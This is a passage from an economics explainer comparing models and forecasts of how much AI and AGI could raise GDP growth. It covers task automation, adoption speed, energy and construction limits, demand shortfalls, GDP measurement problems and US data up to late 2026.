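That result follows largely from the model's assumption that better research does not produce better AI. The model can account for gains from self-improving AI only through the assumed cost savings. Korinek and colleagues therefore call their estimate of AI's effect on innovation a likely lower bound. Korinek also co-wrote the paper with Davidson and Halperin in which automating software research leads to explosive growth. The two papers' results differ so much largely because the second includes the feedback from research to AI.

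The model also leaves out rapid progress in robotics, which is the main reason it stops at 2030. It leaves out recessions too. In the extreme scenario, almost 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed. In reality, these people would spend less and other firms would lose customers, so the scenario's GDP figures may be too high even if AI develops as assumed.

Korinek and colleagues give no probabilities for the three scenarios, and think none is implausible on current data. The scenarios hardly differ before 2028, so GDP figures from 2026 and 2027 will be little help in telling which one is coming. Data on how often people use AI and how much it saves them could distinguish between the scenarios sooner.

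### Why the results differ so much

Some of the gap between 0.07 and 30 comes from comparing different quantities. Acemoglu's figure is an average yearly gain in TFP over a decade, whereas GATE's 30 percent is the growth rate of total output in its fastest years. These measures can differ widely even within one scenario. The MIT Stone Center calculates that, in the extreme scenario, AI adds an average of 2.1 points a year to TFP growth but raises GDP growth in the final year by more than 13 points.

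Models can give very different growth rates for the same share of tasks affected by AI. Aghion and Bunel's inputs imply that AI affects 30 percent of the economy's tasks, the same share as in the extreme scenario and in GATE when growth passes 20 percent. But they forecast 0.68 percentage points of additional TFP growth a year. Their total TFP gain, 6.8 percent, is about half the gain in the extreme scenario, and they spread it evenly over ten years, while most of the extreme scenario's gain comes in the last two. They also leave out the additional capital that accounts for much of the GDP growth in the other two models.

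Growth is faster in GATE than in the extreme scenario mainly because GATE's digital workers can multiply. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI cuts the cost of a task by 55 percent, so the same resources can do about 2.2 times as much of it. In GATE, the economy can keep adding digital workers until it has as much of the task done as it can use. Korinek and colleagues' assumption suits AI that firms fit into their existing work, while GATE's is closer to AGI.

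The table compares the models, with Korinek and Suh's main AGI scenario added as an example of full automation.

| Model | Share of tasks | σ | Capital supply | AI's effect on research | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 4.6% in ten years | Not needed | Not part of the TFP estimate | None | TFP growth +0.07 points a year |
| Aghion and Bunel | 30% in ten years | Not needed | Not part of the TFP estimate | None | TFP growth +0.68 points a year |
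| Korinek and colleagues, modest | 4% by 2030 | 0.5 | +3% for each 1% rise in rental price | Very small | GDP growth of 2.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, substantial | 12% by 2030 | 0.5 | Same | Very small | GDP growth of 5.4% |
| Korinek and colleagues, extreme | 30% by 2030 | 0.5 | Same | Very small | GDP growth of 15.4% |
| *GATE*, with three brakes | 40% | 0.6 | Planner invests; fast expansion costs more | Indirect, through spending on chip and AI software research | GDP growth of 12% |
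| *GATE*, standard | 30% | 0.6 | Same | Same | GDP growth above 20% |
| Korinek and Suh, AGI | 100% after 20 years | 0.5 | Households save over half of output | None | GDP growth of 18% |

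## Adoption, physical inputs and demand

GATE counts a task as automated as soon as AI can do it. In practice someone has to buy the AI, reorganise the work around it, find electricity for the chips and sell the additional output. Any of these steps could take decades. Largely for this reason, Moll and Imas call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and prefer a baseline of 4 to 5 percent. Moll has also bet money against growth of 15 percent in any year through 2033.

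Moll and Imas list five assumptions behind forecasts of double-digit growth:

1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, and not on things that still need people or scarce materials.
3. Someone buys the additional output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so technology improves explosively.

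They argue that all five conditions must hold. If each had a 70 percent chance and the five were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17 percent. But the conditions are not independent, because AI that could automate research would also help firms automate everything else. The fifth may not be necessary, because growth reaches 18 percent in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario without help from research.

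The fourth, cyberattacks, would have to destroy an additional 4 percent of output every year to cut growth from 15 to 10 percent a year. After a decade, the losses would add up to more than a third of output. Attacks might do more harm by making firms afraid to let AI run anything important.

### How long firms take to adopt a technology

America's first commercial power station opened in 1882, but electricity did not overtake steam as the main source of mechanical power until 1920, according to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* The microprocessor went on sale in 1971 and was still spreading in 1990. Karpathy expects AI to spread slowly too.

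AI has spread faster than this, at least by simple measures. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18 percent of US firms used AI at the end of 2025, three years after the launch of ChatGPT. The share had grown by 68 percent in the year to September. In a separate survey of individuals, about 41 percent said they used generative AI for work. The figures differ partly because a survey of firms can count a shop with three employees and a bank with 100,000 equally.

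These figures are a poor measure of how much work AI does. A factory with electric lights in 1900 would likewise have counted as an adopter of electricity, years before its machines ran on it. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that most firms use AI lightly or not at all. Executives surveyed for *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describe adoption as widespread but shallow. They report productivity gains, mostly from innovation and higher demand rather than lower costs, but the measured gains are smaller than the ones they perceive.

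In the task model, for automation to produce long-run growth of 10 percent a year, machines must take over 5 percent of the remaining tasks each year if σ is 0.5, or 7 percent if σ is 0.3. At those rates, they would take over between half and two-thirds of the remaining tasks in 15 years. Jones and Tonetti estimate a past rate of 2 percent a year, at which machines would take over about a quarter in the same period.

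In his debate with Clancy, Besiroglu gives two reasons why AI could be this much faster. Earlier machines each automated a small part of production, and firms had to make many expensive changes at the same time to use them. AI that can do whatever a person can could take over many tasks at once, with fewer changes. Engineers also had to design each earlier machine for its job, whereas developers can make a model better at many tasks by training it with more computing power.

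Besiroglu's first reason applies only to AI that needs little help from people. The surveys mostly describe AI that assists workers, so they can't show how quickly firms would adopt AI that replaces workers.

### If potential output is already doubling

Even slow adoption does not keep growth low for long in Cunningham's example, where potential output (what the economy could produce if everyone used AGI fully) doubles every year and actual output closes 3.5 percent of the gap. If both start at 1, then after t years:

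actual output = last year's output + 0.035 × (2^t − last year's output)

After five years, potential output is 32 and actual output is 2.9. After ten years, they are 1,024 and 70. By then, actual output is growing almost as fast as potential output and lags it by about four years. The lag is closer to five years if firms respond only to the gap at the start of each year.

The calculation assumes that potential output is already doubling. The table compares this with two slower cases and leaves out ordinary growth. The middle column uses the earlier example of AI workers, in which the number of AIs starts at 100 million and doubles every year while capital also grows. The last column assumes that AI raises potential output by 10 percent a year.

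| Year | Potential output doubles every year | 100 million AI workers, doubling every year | AI raises potential output by 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5% | 2.5% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 21% | 8% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 56% | 21% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 92% | 56% | 3.2% |
| 10 | 98% | 78% | 4.1% |

Adding ordinary growth of 2 percent to the last column gives about 4 percent in the fifth year and 6 percent in the tenth, close to Moll and Imas's baseline. The middle column is a problem for them, however, because if AGI arrived in 2035 and spread at that rate, growth would pass 10 percent in 2039, within their 10 to 15 years.

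Cunningham's rule also lets adoption speed up without limit as the gap widens, so a hundredfold gap would make the economy grow by about 350 percent in a year. A more cautious version closes 3.5 percent of the logarithmic gap each year, so a tenfold gap produces growth of about 8 percent and a hundredfold gap about 17 percent.

Even in this version, if potential output doubles every year, growth reaches 12 percent in the fifth year and 23 percent in the tenth. If AI raises potential output by 10 percent a year, it adds only about 3 percentage points to growth in the tenth year. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason to expect several more years of ordinary growth, but a weak reason to doubt fast growth in the long run. How fast potential output can grow matters more, and that depends partly on things that are slow to build.

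### Energy, chips and construction time

Cunningham accepts that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth, but in his own example electricity could soon become a problem. The first 100 million AIs each run on the equivalent of one H100 chip, which draws about 700 watts, or roughly twice that with its share of servers and cooling. Together they would need about 140 gigawatts. American power stations produce about 500 gigawatts on average, so if chips became no more efficient, two doublings in the number of AIs would take demand past the US supply. Five would take it past the world's supply, roughly 3,500 gigawatts.

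But chips become more efficient. If the power needed for each calculation fell by a third every year, the chips' use of electricity would grow by a third a year instead of doubling. They would then need the entire US supply after four or five years, and the world's after about eleven. Software improves too, by 2.5-fold a year on Tadepalli's estimate, so the number of AIs could double every year without any new chips.

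Electricity is harder to save in physical work, because software cannot lower the melting point of steel. A physical economy that doubles every year or two needs power stations that multiply nearly as fast. In Binder's model, the first doubling of electricity generation takes about four years, which is growth of 19 percent a year. The United States generated hardly any more electricity in 2020 than in 2005. Demand was also flat, so this does not show how fast supply could grow, but it does leave American firms with little recent practice at expanding it.

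Data centres are already straining some supplies. Carollo and colleagues find that investment in them has surged and that prices have climbed for direct inputs such as memory chips. These increases, together with higher software prices, have raised headline inflation. When prices rise, some of the extra spending covers the higher prices instead of buying more equipment, so the investment figures overstate the growth in real output.

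High prices also give firms a reason to build more chip factories and power stations, but these take years to finish. The effect on growth is easy to calculate in the Y = BK model, in which machines do all the work. If new capital starts producing only T years after people pay for it, growth solves:

g = sB/(1+g)^T − δ

The longer new capital takes to start up after people pay for it, the smaller the economy was when they paid. The table uses the same saving rate (25 percent) and depreciation rate (5 percent) as before.

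| Wait before new capital produces | Growth if B is 1.4 | Growth if B is 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 10% |
| 1 year | 23% | 8.8% |
| 2 years | 19.5% | 7.9% |
| 5 years | 13.5% | 6.1% |
| 10 years | 9.3% | 4.6% |

Construction time therefore lowers the fastest growth forecasts the most. A two-year delay, about the time needed to build a data centre, cuts growth of 30 percent by a third. A ten-year delay, which Cowen thinks is possible for new nuclear power, keeps it below 10 percent. Some capital takes less time to build, though, and investors would choose it when speed matters. Robots could also shorten construction by working through the night.

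Land and minerals raise a different problem because people cannot manufacture them. If they earn 5 percent of income and their supply never grows, output can rise at most 20-fold with σ at 0.5 and 3.6-fold with σ at 0.3, the same limits that human tasks with that share would impose. Over 20 years, those rises would mean growth of about 16 percent and less than 7 percent a year, respectively. How well other inputs can replace land and minerals therefore matters more than the small share of income they earn today.

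The supply of minerals can grow, because high prices lead firms to reopen old mines, recycle more and dig up poorer ores. But a new mine can take more than a decade to go from discovery to first output. Limits on mineral supply are therefore a better reason to doubt double-digit growth by 2040 than by 2080.

### Regulation and slow sectors

The economist Tyler Cowen is optimistic about AI but expects it to raise annual growth by only about half a percentage point, an estimate he calls "very much a guess" in *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025). *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026) summarises a mid-2026 keynote in which he still forecast a rise from about 2 to about 2.5 percent.

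Cowen told Patel in 2024 that about half of the US economy would be slow to use AI. His rough figures were 18 percent for government consumption, almost 20 percent for health care and 6 or 7 percent for education, with non-profits making up the rest of that half. These sectors overlap, since governments run most schools and many hospitals are non-profit, so half is probably too high. Cowen expects it to take perhaps 30 years to replace organisations that fail to use AI.

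Even if slow sectors do make up half the economy, they do not by themselves explain Cowen's estimate. If that half keeps growing at 2 percent, the other half needs to grow at only 3 percent for GDP to grow at 2.5 percent. If the other half grew at 20 percent, GDP would grow by about 11 percent in the first year. With σ at 0.5, growth would then fall as people spent more of their income on the slow sectors, but it would still average about 7 percent over the first decade.

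Cowen's argument therefore also requires bottlenecks in the fast half. He expects that some workers will resist AI, energy will be scarce, and regulators will not work any faster. He argues that even if AI produced ten times as many good ideas for drugs, the pace of drug approval would limit how many reached patients. In *The Economist on the speed of AI take-off* (2025), he writes that stronger AI makes the weaknesses of the other factors of production matter more.

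He also suggested to Patel that a drug that used to take 20 years might take 10. If everything arrived ten years earlier and growth then continued at its old rate of 2 percent, output would end up 22 percent higher than otherwise. Adding half a percentage point a year to growth for 40 years gives the same gain, so this example fits his estimate well. But if each invention builds on the last, halving the time for each one doubles the pace of progress, and growth rises from 2 to 4 percent. His estimate requires most of the gain to be a one-time increase in output rather than a lasting rise in growth.

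Patel replied that AI could supply a thousand times as many workers to every barbershop and restaurant, not just to Google. He also thought it contradictory to believe that better institutions could raise growth a lot but billions of very capable workers could not. Cowen answered that each factor has diminishing returns, and that he was not sure even doubling the world's population would noticeably change the growth rate. He said that much of sub-Saharan Africa lacks reliable clean water, although the intelligence needed to provide it is not scarce.

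The water example shows that intelligence alone is not enough. Building water systems also takes engineers, construction workers, honest officials and money, though AGI with robots could supply at least the first two. Cowen also points out that people with higher IQs earn only modestly more, so greater intelligence may not raise productivity much. Cunningham answers that his calculation adds workers rather than smarter ones.

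Cunningham argues that regulation would have to keep tightening to keep growth low. A law that permanently held output to half of its potential would not change the long-run growth rate. If potential output doubled every year while actual output grew by 2.5 percent, then after ten years regulation would be holding output to about one eight-hundredth of its potential. Firms would have enormous incentives to evade such rules, as would regions to break away from the countries that imposed them.

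This is convincing for a world in which potential output is already doubling. Before then, regulation could slow earlier steps, such as building power stations, and the losses from the delay would be much harder to see. Cowen expects opposition to grow as AI starts to change how the world looks, because many people will not want their children to grow up in a different kind of world. He calls this a massive fight and does not predict who will win. Governments have kept nuclear power and genetically modified crops rare in many rich countries for decades, but neither offered gains on this scale to the countries that allowed them.

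### Who would buy the output?

Moll and Imas's third assumption is about demand. If AI replaces most workers, the people who used to buy most goods will have no wages to spend. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, an essay on Imas's blog, illustrates the worry with an imaginary island of 100 workers and 10 owners who live on fish and coconuts. When nets can catch fish by themselves, all the workers switch to harvesting coconuts. When machines can harvest the coconuts too, the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items although its machines could produce 10,000.

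The essay turns this into a small model, in which firms produce only what people buy:

output = baseline spending / (1 − m)

Baseline spending does not depend on income, and m is the fraction of each additional dollar of income that people spend. Workers spend 90 cents of each additional dollar, and owners spend 20 cents. If workers receive 60 percent of income, m is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2, or 0.62. With baseline spending of 38, output is 100.

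AGI then cuts the workers' share to 5 percent, which lowers m to 0.235. Prices fall by 30 percent, but people already have most of what they want, so baseline spending rises only to 40. Output falls to 40/0.765, or about 52, which is about half its previous level even though the economy can produce far more than before.

This result assumes that nobody invests the money owners do not spend. With these numbers, output would fall whenever the labour share dropped below 57 percent. In the United States, the share has fallen from above 60 percent to 53 percent since the early 2000s without such a fall in output. Investment, borrowing and government spending must have made up for any lost demand.

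In a version of the essay's model that includes investment, 15 percent of output initially goes into new capital. After AGI, that share would have to exceed half to keep total spending from falling. The essay considers this unrealistic unless many more investments become profitable. They do in Korinek and Suh's AGI scenario, so households willingly save 56 percent of output, and their saving funds growth rather than causing the slump seen in the essay's model.

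The outcome therefore depends on whether firms expect new machines to be profitable. Rungcharoenkitkul (2026), in *Transformative AI and demand bottlenecks*, argues that they may not, because automation raises investment's share of output and leaves a smaller consumer market to reward further innovation. The Bank for International Settlements' *Annual Economic Report 2026* describes how firms that foresee this may decide not to automate the next task, in which case productivity stalls even though the technology works.

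Consumption can grow even as its share of output falls, however. If that share fell from 75 to 44 percent while output grew by 18 percent a year, consumers would be buying more than before within about four years. The danger is in the first few years, when each firm's investment pays off only if other firms also invest, so pessimism that led them all to wait would be self-fulfilling.

Central banks can help prevent this. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, find that automation can cause a slump by moving income away from workers, and that expansionary monetary policy can turn the slump into a boom. This works less well when interest rates are already too low to cut much further.

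Owners could also spend more themselves. In the essay's example without investment, output would stay at 100 if owners spent about 58 cents of each additional dollar instead of 20. The price of artificial light has fallen by a factor of 40,000 since 1800, but people do not use 40,000 times as much of it. Falling prices alone may therefore not lead owners to spend that much, but new products might. Few people in 1800 could have imagined wanting air conditioning or video games, and very rich owners might pay a great deal for a longer life.

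The essay concludes that output is unlikely to shrink, but that weak demand could push growth towards the lower end of current forecasts. To counter this, it suggests a sovereign wealth fund, like Alaska's, that gives everyone a share of the income from capital. In the example without investment, wages and dividends together would have to bring workers' share of income back to about 57 percent, so the fund would have to pay out roughly half of national income. The fund could be much smaller if investment replaced part of the missing demand.

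## Whether GDP would record the change

AGI could change life a great deal while real GDP grew slowly, because real GDP growth averages the growth of different goods and services, weighted by their shares of spending, and those shares shift as people change what they buy. Moll and Imas specify that Moll's bet against 15 percent growth is about US real GDP per person, so he could win it even if AI had transformed the country.

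### How statisticians average growth

Each good counts in proportion to its share of spending:

real GDP growth = share₁ × growth₁ + share₂ × growth₂ + …

Suppose the output of computing doubles every year, people spend 5 percent of their money on it, and the output of everything else grows by 1 percent a year. Real GDP then grows by about 6 percent a year (0.05 × 100 + 0.95 × 1).

This growth does not last. With σ at 0.5, doubling the amount of computing cuts its price to about a quarter, so people spend only about half as much on it.

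| Year | Computing's share of spending at the start | Growth, using that share | Growth, official formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6.0% | 4.1% |
| 2 | 2.6% | 3.6% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 1.3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| 5 | 0.3% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| 10 | 0.01% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

After ten years the economy produces about a thousand times as much computing, but real GDP has risen by less than 20 percent.

The official figures are lower at first because the Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) uses prices from both years. In an example from BEA's *Estimating Methods* (2023), people buy 10 apples at 20 cents and 30 oranges at 10 cents in the first year, then 20 apples at 25 cents and 20 oranges at 20 cents in the second. Output rises by 20 percent at the first year's prices but by only 6 percent at the second year's. BEA takes the geometric mean of the two output ratios, which gives growth of 12.7 percent, and multiplies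 the yearly ratios together to get growth over longer periods.

Until 1996, BEA instead valued every year's output at the prices of a single base year. By that method, GDP in the computing example would be 52 times its original level after ten years, even though people would place little value on most of the extra computing. If computing is a poor substitute for the other things people want, slow measured growth is accurate, for the same reason as in the Baumol effect.

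### How new goods can slow measured growth

Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, explains that real GDP is a reliable guide to how well off people are only if everyone has the same tastes and divides their spending between goods in the same proportions however rich they become. Economists call such preferences homothetic. Real preferences are not homothetic, since a starving person spends a much larger share of income on food than a billionaire does.

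Trammell imagines an economy that produces only food, with output growing 5 percent a year. Then someone invents string quartets, whose output grows only 1 percent a year. People already have plenty to eat, so they spend more and more of their money on music, and real GDP growth falls from 5 percent towards 1 percent. They are still better off, because they have as much food as before and music as well.

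If the quartets later disappeared, real GDP would fall further and end up lower than if nobody had invented them, although people would have the same amount of food. *When GDP Misleads* (Trammell and Jones, 2026) shows that the gap between the two GDP figures can grow without limit.

In an interview with Epoch AI, Trammell made a similar point about an empire whose only product is horses. Five horses are better than one, but someone might still prefer a modern middle-class life to any number of horses. But an index that doubles whenever the number of horses doubles will rank the empire above the United States once it has enough horses.

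AGI could slow measured growth by inventing many new goods. Suppose a fixed number of researchers can raise the output of a single good by 5 percent a year. If they divide their time equally among ten goods, and progress on one does not help the others, the output of each grows by 0.5 percent a year. People may well prefer the greater variety, but real GDP will grow a tenth as fast.

### Hyperbolic goods

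Trammell also has a model in which GDP growth stays constant even though the output of every good grows hyperbolically. Each good's output becomes infinite at a particular date, when the good becomes free, and later goods reach that point later. People can get only limited satisfaction from any one good, so they buy many different goods.

At any time, some goods are already free and others are still too expensive to be worth buying. People spend all their money on the goods in between. If i is the time left until a good becomes free, counted in units that make i equal to 1 when people first buy it, then:

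- quantity bought = −log(i)
- weight in spending = −4i × log(i)
- growth of quantity = −1/(i × log(i))

Multiplying the last two gives 4, whatever the value of i. Goods that grow very fast have a correspondingly small share of spending, so GDP growth is always 400 percent per unit of time. The length of the unit is arbitrary. If a good takes 200 years to go from its first sale to being free, GDP grows by 2 percent a year.

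| Years until the good is free | Growth in quantity per year | Spending on it, compared with its peak |
|---|---|---|
| 180 | 5.3% | 26% |
| 74 | 1.4% | 100% |
| 20 | 2.2% | 63% |
| 2 | 11% | 13% |
| 0.2 | 72% | 2% |

Trammell compares these goods to books. Anyone can now open as many free copies of the *Canterbury Tales* as they like, but readers spend their money on new books, which are still scarce.

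The result holds only if new goods keep arriving forever, people keep wanting them, and people eventually want no more of each old good. If people always spent even 1 percent of their income on a good whose output growth rate rose without limit, GDP growth would rise without limit too.

The model also supports Karpathy's forecast less than it first appears to, because its GDP growth depends on how quickly goods become free. If AGI made goods free 20 years after they were first sold, instead of 200, growth would rise from 2 to 20 percent a year. Growth would stay at 2 percent only if AGI made existing goods abundant without making new goods arrive sooner.

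Trammell tentatively guesses that something like this helps explain why growth in rich countries has been so steady. He cites research by James Bessen showing that several important kinds of goods first gained and then lost share in GDP as they became more abundant. Horii's *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* (2024) also finds that a constant flow of new goods can produce steady measured growth, even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods do not grow exponentially. But nobody seems to have measured how spending shifts across a large range of goods, so we do not know how strong the effect is.

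Trammell's median estimate is that GDP growth will peak at about ten times today's rate. This takes into account various reasons growth might be slow, including a roughly one in three chance that something in fixed supply, such as natural beaches or human company, will permanently hold back GDP before its growth rate has risen more than tenfold. He told Epoch AI that it would be "pretty weird" if new goods kept growth as low as it is now indefinitely, but that they might keep it fairly low for a while after the world had started to look very different.

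### Quality, free services and unpaid work

Even if everyone had homothetic preferences, statisticians would have trouble measuring new and better products. They usually calculate real output by dividing spending on a product by a price index. If the index leaves out an improvement in quality, real GDP leaves it out too.

Statisticians often use a matched-model index, which follows the price of exactly the same product from month to month. This works well for potatoes but badly for products that improve mainly through new models. A hedonic index instead estimates statistically how much of a price difference is due to quality. BEA says hedonic indexes are more accurate when products change quickly.

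The history of lighting is the best-known example of this problem. The economist William Nordhaus measured the light from 20 pounds of burning wood and from sesame oil in a Roman lamp, according to the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*. *Do Real-Output and Real-Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (Nordhaus, 1996) tracked the price of light itself instead of the price of lamps and fuel, and found that traditional indexes had overstated price growth by a factor of 900 to 1,600 since about 1800.

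Over two centuries, the error averages a little under 4 percent a year. If people spent 1 percent of their income on light, correcting the error would add less than 0.04 percentage points to annual growth. An error this large for one product therefore has little effect on GDP unless statisticians make similar errors for many others.

The same problem affects AI. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, combined the list prices of AI models with their benchmark scores. From January 2025 to July 2026, the price of a given level of capability fell by about 40 percent a year (95 percent confidence interval, 10 to 59 percent). The fall was only about 7 percent a year when measured with matched-model methods, which leave out the gain when a better model enters at a similar price. The Bureau of Labor Statistics uses matched models for software in the consumer price index.

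If households spent 1 percent of GDP on AI services, switching to Zhu's index would add a little under half a percentage point to GDP growth. The switch would add nothing for AI that firms use to make other products, because GDP counts only the final product. Zhu's prices are per token, the unit of text that AI companies charge for, and the data do not show that the cost of completing a task has fallen similarly.

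Better price indexes do not help much with free services. For *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in exchange for a sum between $1 and $500. In March 2026, the average user wanted $124.50. Multiplying this by 115 million users and 12 months gives $172 billion a year. Nguyen's *What is generative AI worth?* updates the figure to $183 billion for July 2026, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

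These figures are uncertain because the average depends heavily on a minority who value AI very highly. Half the users surveyed in March would have accepted about $11 to give up AI. The true average could be lower or higher, because nobody actually had to give it up and 12 percent of users refused even $500.

The increase of $67 billion is about 0.2 percent of US GDP, so counting it would have raised that year's growth by about 0.2 percentage points. GDP growth would be understated by 10 percentage points only if the unrecorded benefits of AI grew by about $3 trillion a year.

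GDP also leaves out unpaid work at home, such as cooking and looking after children. If someone uses a free chatbot to prepare a tax return instead of paying an accountant $200, recorded spending on accountants falls by $200. GDP recovers if the client spends the money on something else and the accountant finds other work, but it still doesn't count the free tax return. AGI could move much more of what people now buy out of GDP in the same way, including legal advice, tuition and, with robots, cleaning and restaurant meals.

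Statisticians could use surveys to estimate many of these missing benefits. Trammell agrees that this would make GDP a better measure, but the invention of string quartets would still lower measured growth.

### When GDP rises but people gain little

Building a data centre adds to GDP before anyone benefits from it. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) reports that US investment in information technology grew at annual rates of 36, 20 and 5 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. Firms imported much of the hardware, which reduced the investment's net contribution to GDP growth.

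Suppose a cloud company spends $10 billion on an American data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips. GDP rises by the other $4 billion. The following year, an AI company rents the data centre for $3 billion and sells $2 billion of subscriptions to households. If the AI company uses the computers only to serve its customers, GDP includes the $2 billion but not the rent, just as it includes a loaf of bread but not the flour. AI companies therefore cannot raise GDP just by selling computing to each other.

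However, spending on developing a model can count as investment. If the AI company rented the data centre to train a new model, the $3 billion could enter GDP even if nobody ever used the model. GDP also makes no deduction for equipment that wears out. If a country's chips are worth 25 percent of GDP and last five years, replacing them costs 5 percent of GDP a year. That spending adds to GDP but only maintains the existing stock of chips. Net domestic product subtracts this loss, so it is a better measure when equipment goes out of date quickly.

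Nguyen points out that accidents, pollution and natural disasters can raise GDP because people spend money on repairs. Most of the benefits of growth may also go to the owners of capital, as they do in the Anthropic Institute's extreme scenario. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes an economy with extremely high measured productivity in which a few people own most of the wealth and others have lost meaningful work.

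### What Karpathy's observation shows

The US Bureau of Economic Analysis was already adjusting computer prices for quality in the 1980s, but GDP left out many of the later benefits of computers because those benefits were free.

Karpathy's observation therefore shows that a technology can change daily life while measured growth stays near 2 percent. This supports his forecast about GDP, and anyone who thinks the statistics missed most of the benefits of computers should expect them to miss some of the benefits of AI too. But the observation is poor evidence that AI will change life only modestly.

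The fact that computers didn't visibly speed up GDP growth is weak evidence about AGI, because AGI could do the work that computers left to people. If AGI with robots raised the output of every good by 20 percent a year, real GDP would grow by 20 percent a year, regardless of how people divided their spending.

Other measures could reveal a change that real GDP missed.

| Measure | What it would show | What it could miss |
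|---|---|---|
| Energy use | Rapid growth in factories, robots and data centres | Better software and medicine that need little energy |
| Output of steel, homes and vehicles | Machines building more machines | New services and better versions of the same goods |
| Life expectancy | Medical progress, with a delay | Most changes unrelated to health |
| Wages | Whether workers share in the gains | Income that goes to owners of capital |

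Adjusting wages for inflation brings back the problem of price indexes. One way around this is to count the hours someone must work to buy a particular thing, such as a month's electricity or a hip operation.

Trammell and Jones propose a broader measure of well-being, based on the value of a statistical life. If workers demand an extra $1,370 a year to accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death, this value is $13.7 million. It rises when life gets better, but also when people get richer and an extra dollar matters less to them. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to separate the two effects:

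growth of lifetime well-being = growth of the value of life + rate at which people discount the future − interest rate

From 1940 to 2024, the value of life in the United States grew by 6.0 percent a year before adjusting for inflation. With a discount rate of 1 percent and an average interest rate of 4.7 percent, well-being grew by 2.3 percent a year, or about sevenfold in total. By a conventional calculation based on consumption, it only doubled.

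The method needs no price index, but it is very sensitive to its inputs. Using an interest rate 1 percentage point higher lowers the estimated growth in well-being by 1 point, and the same calculation implies that Americans' well-being has fallen by 0.5 percent a year since 1980. The method is therefore not yet precise enough to detect the effects of AI over a few years.

Energy and physical output are easier to measure. If robots and factories were multiplying as fast as Binder thinks possible, production of electricity, steel and machinery would double every few years, even if people spent most of their money on something new that was still scarce.

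## What the data and the forecasters say

By December 2026, US growth had not clearly departed from its past rate. BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put real GDP growth in the third quarter at an annual rate of 4.3 percent, meaning output would grow that much in a year at the same pace. But quarterly rates swing widely. Growth was 2.2 percent in the second quarter, and Brown's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026) reports only 0.2 percent for the last quarter of 2025. Over the four quarters to September 2026, real GDP rose by about 2.2 percent, very close to Karpathy's forecast.

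US labour productivity, or output per hour, grew at an annual rate of 4.9 percent in the third quarter and by 2.4 percent over the year, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The 2.4 percent figure is about the average since 1889 and below the 3.1 percent a year of the computer boom.

The statistical agencies have also revised these figures a lot.

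| Growth | Earlier estimate | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Real GDP, second quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 1.5% | 2.2% |
| Real GDP, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.4% | 4.3% |
| Output per hour, third quarter of 2026 (annual rate) | 3.6% | 4.9% |
| Output per hour, year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.1% | 2.4% |

On 30 October, Baker (2026) wrote in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that he expected productivity growth for the quarter to be slightly above 2 percent. The first official estimate, published within a week, was 3.6 percent, and the current estimate is more than twice what he expected.

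Aghion and Bunel expect AI to add 0.68 percentage points a year to TFP growth, which is no larger than some of these revisions. If productivity growth typically strays from its average by 1 point in a given year for reasons unrelated to AI, economists would need about nine years of data to be reasonably sure of a 0.68-point increase, and more than 800 years to be reasonably sure of Acemoglu's 0.07. An increase of 10 points would be obvious within a year or so. Economists can therefore tell from the data that explosive growth has not started, but they can't yet distinguish a small effect from none.

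### Building data centres and using AI

Some of the recent growth came from building data centres, not from using AI. James Knightley, an economist at the bank ING, calculated that investment in data centres, software and information processing equipment accounted for 50.2 percent of US growth in the year to the second quarter of 2026. His calculation does not subtract imports, and it predates the upward revision to that quarter's GDP.

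Subtracting imports greatly reduces AI's measured contribution to growth. Soto, Thieu and Allen (2026) set out data for tracking AI's effects in *The AI Buildout and the Economy*. They estimate that AI spending added about 0.73 percentage points to first-quarter growth of 2.1 percent, according to Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026). AI's contribution would have been larger if net imports of computers and parts had not subtracted 0.45 points. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026).

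Like growth accounting, these calculations cannot show how large the economy would have been without AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates this with the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was about $840 billion a year. This spending had risen by 1.3 percent of GDP relative to its earlier trend, but about 1 percentage point of that went on imported equipment. Furman finds that the boom had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent in total since mid-2024.

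Including the extra spending by shareholders during the stock market boom brings the total to 0.6 percent, or less than 0.3 points of growth a year over a little more than two years. Investment has to keep rising to sustain that contribution, because data-centre spending that stays high but stops growing adds nothing to growth. Furman estimates that if the data-centre boom ended and the share gains disappeared, growth would be about half a point lower the next year and a quarter of a point lower the year after.

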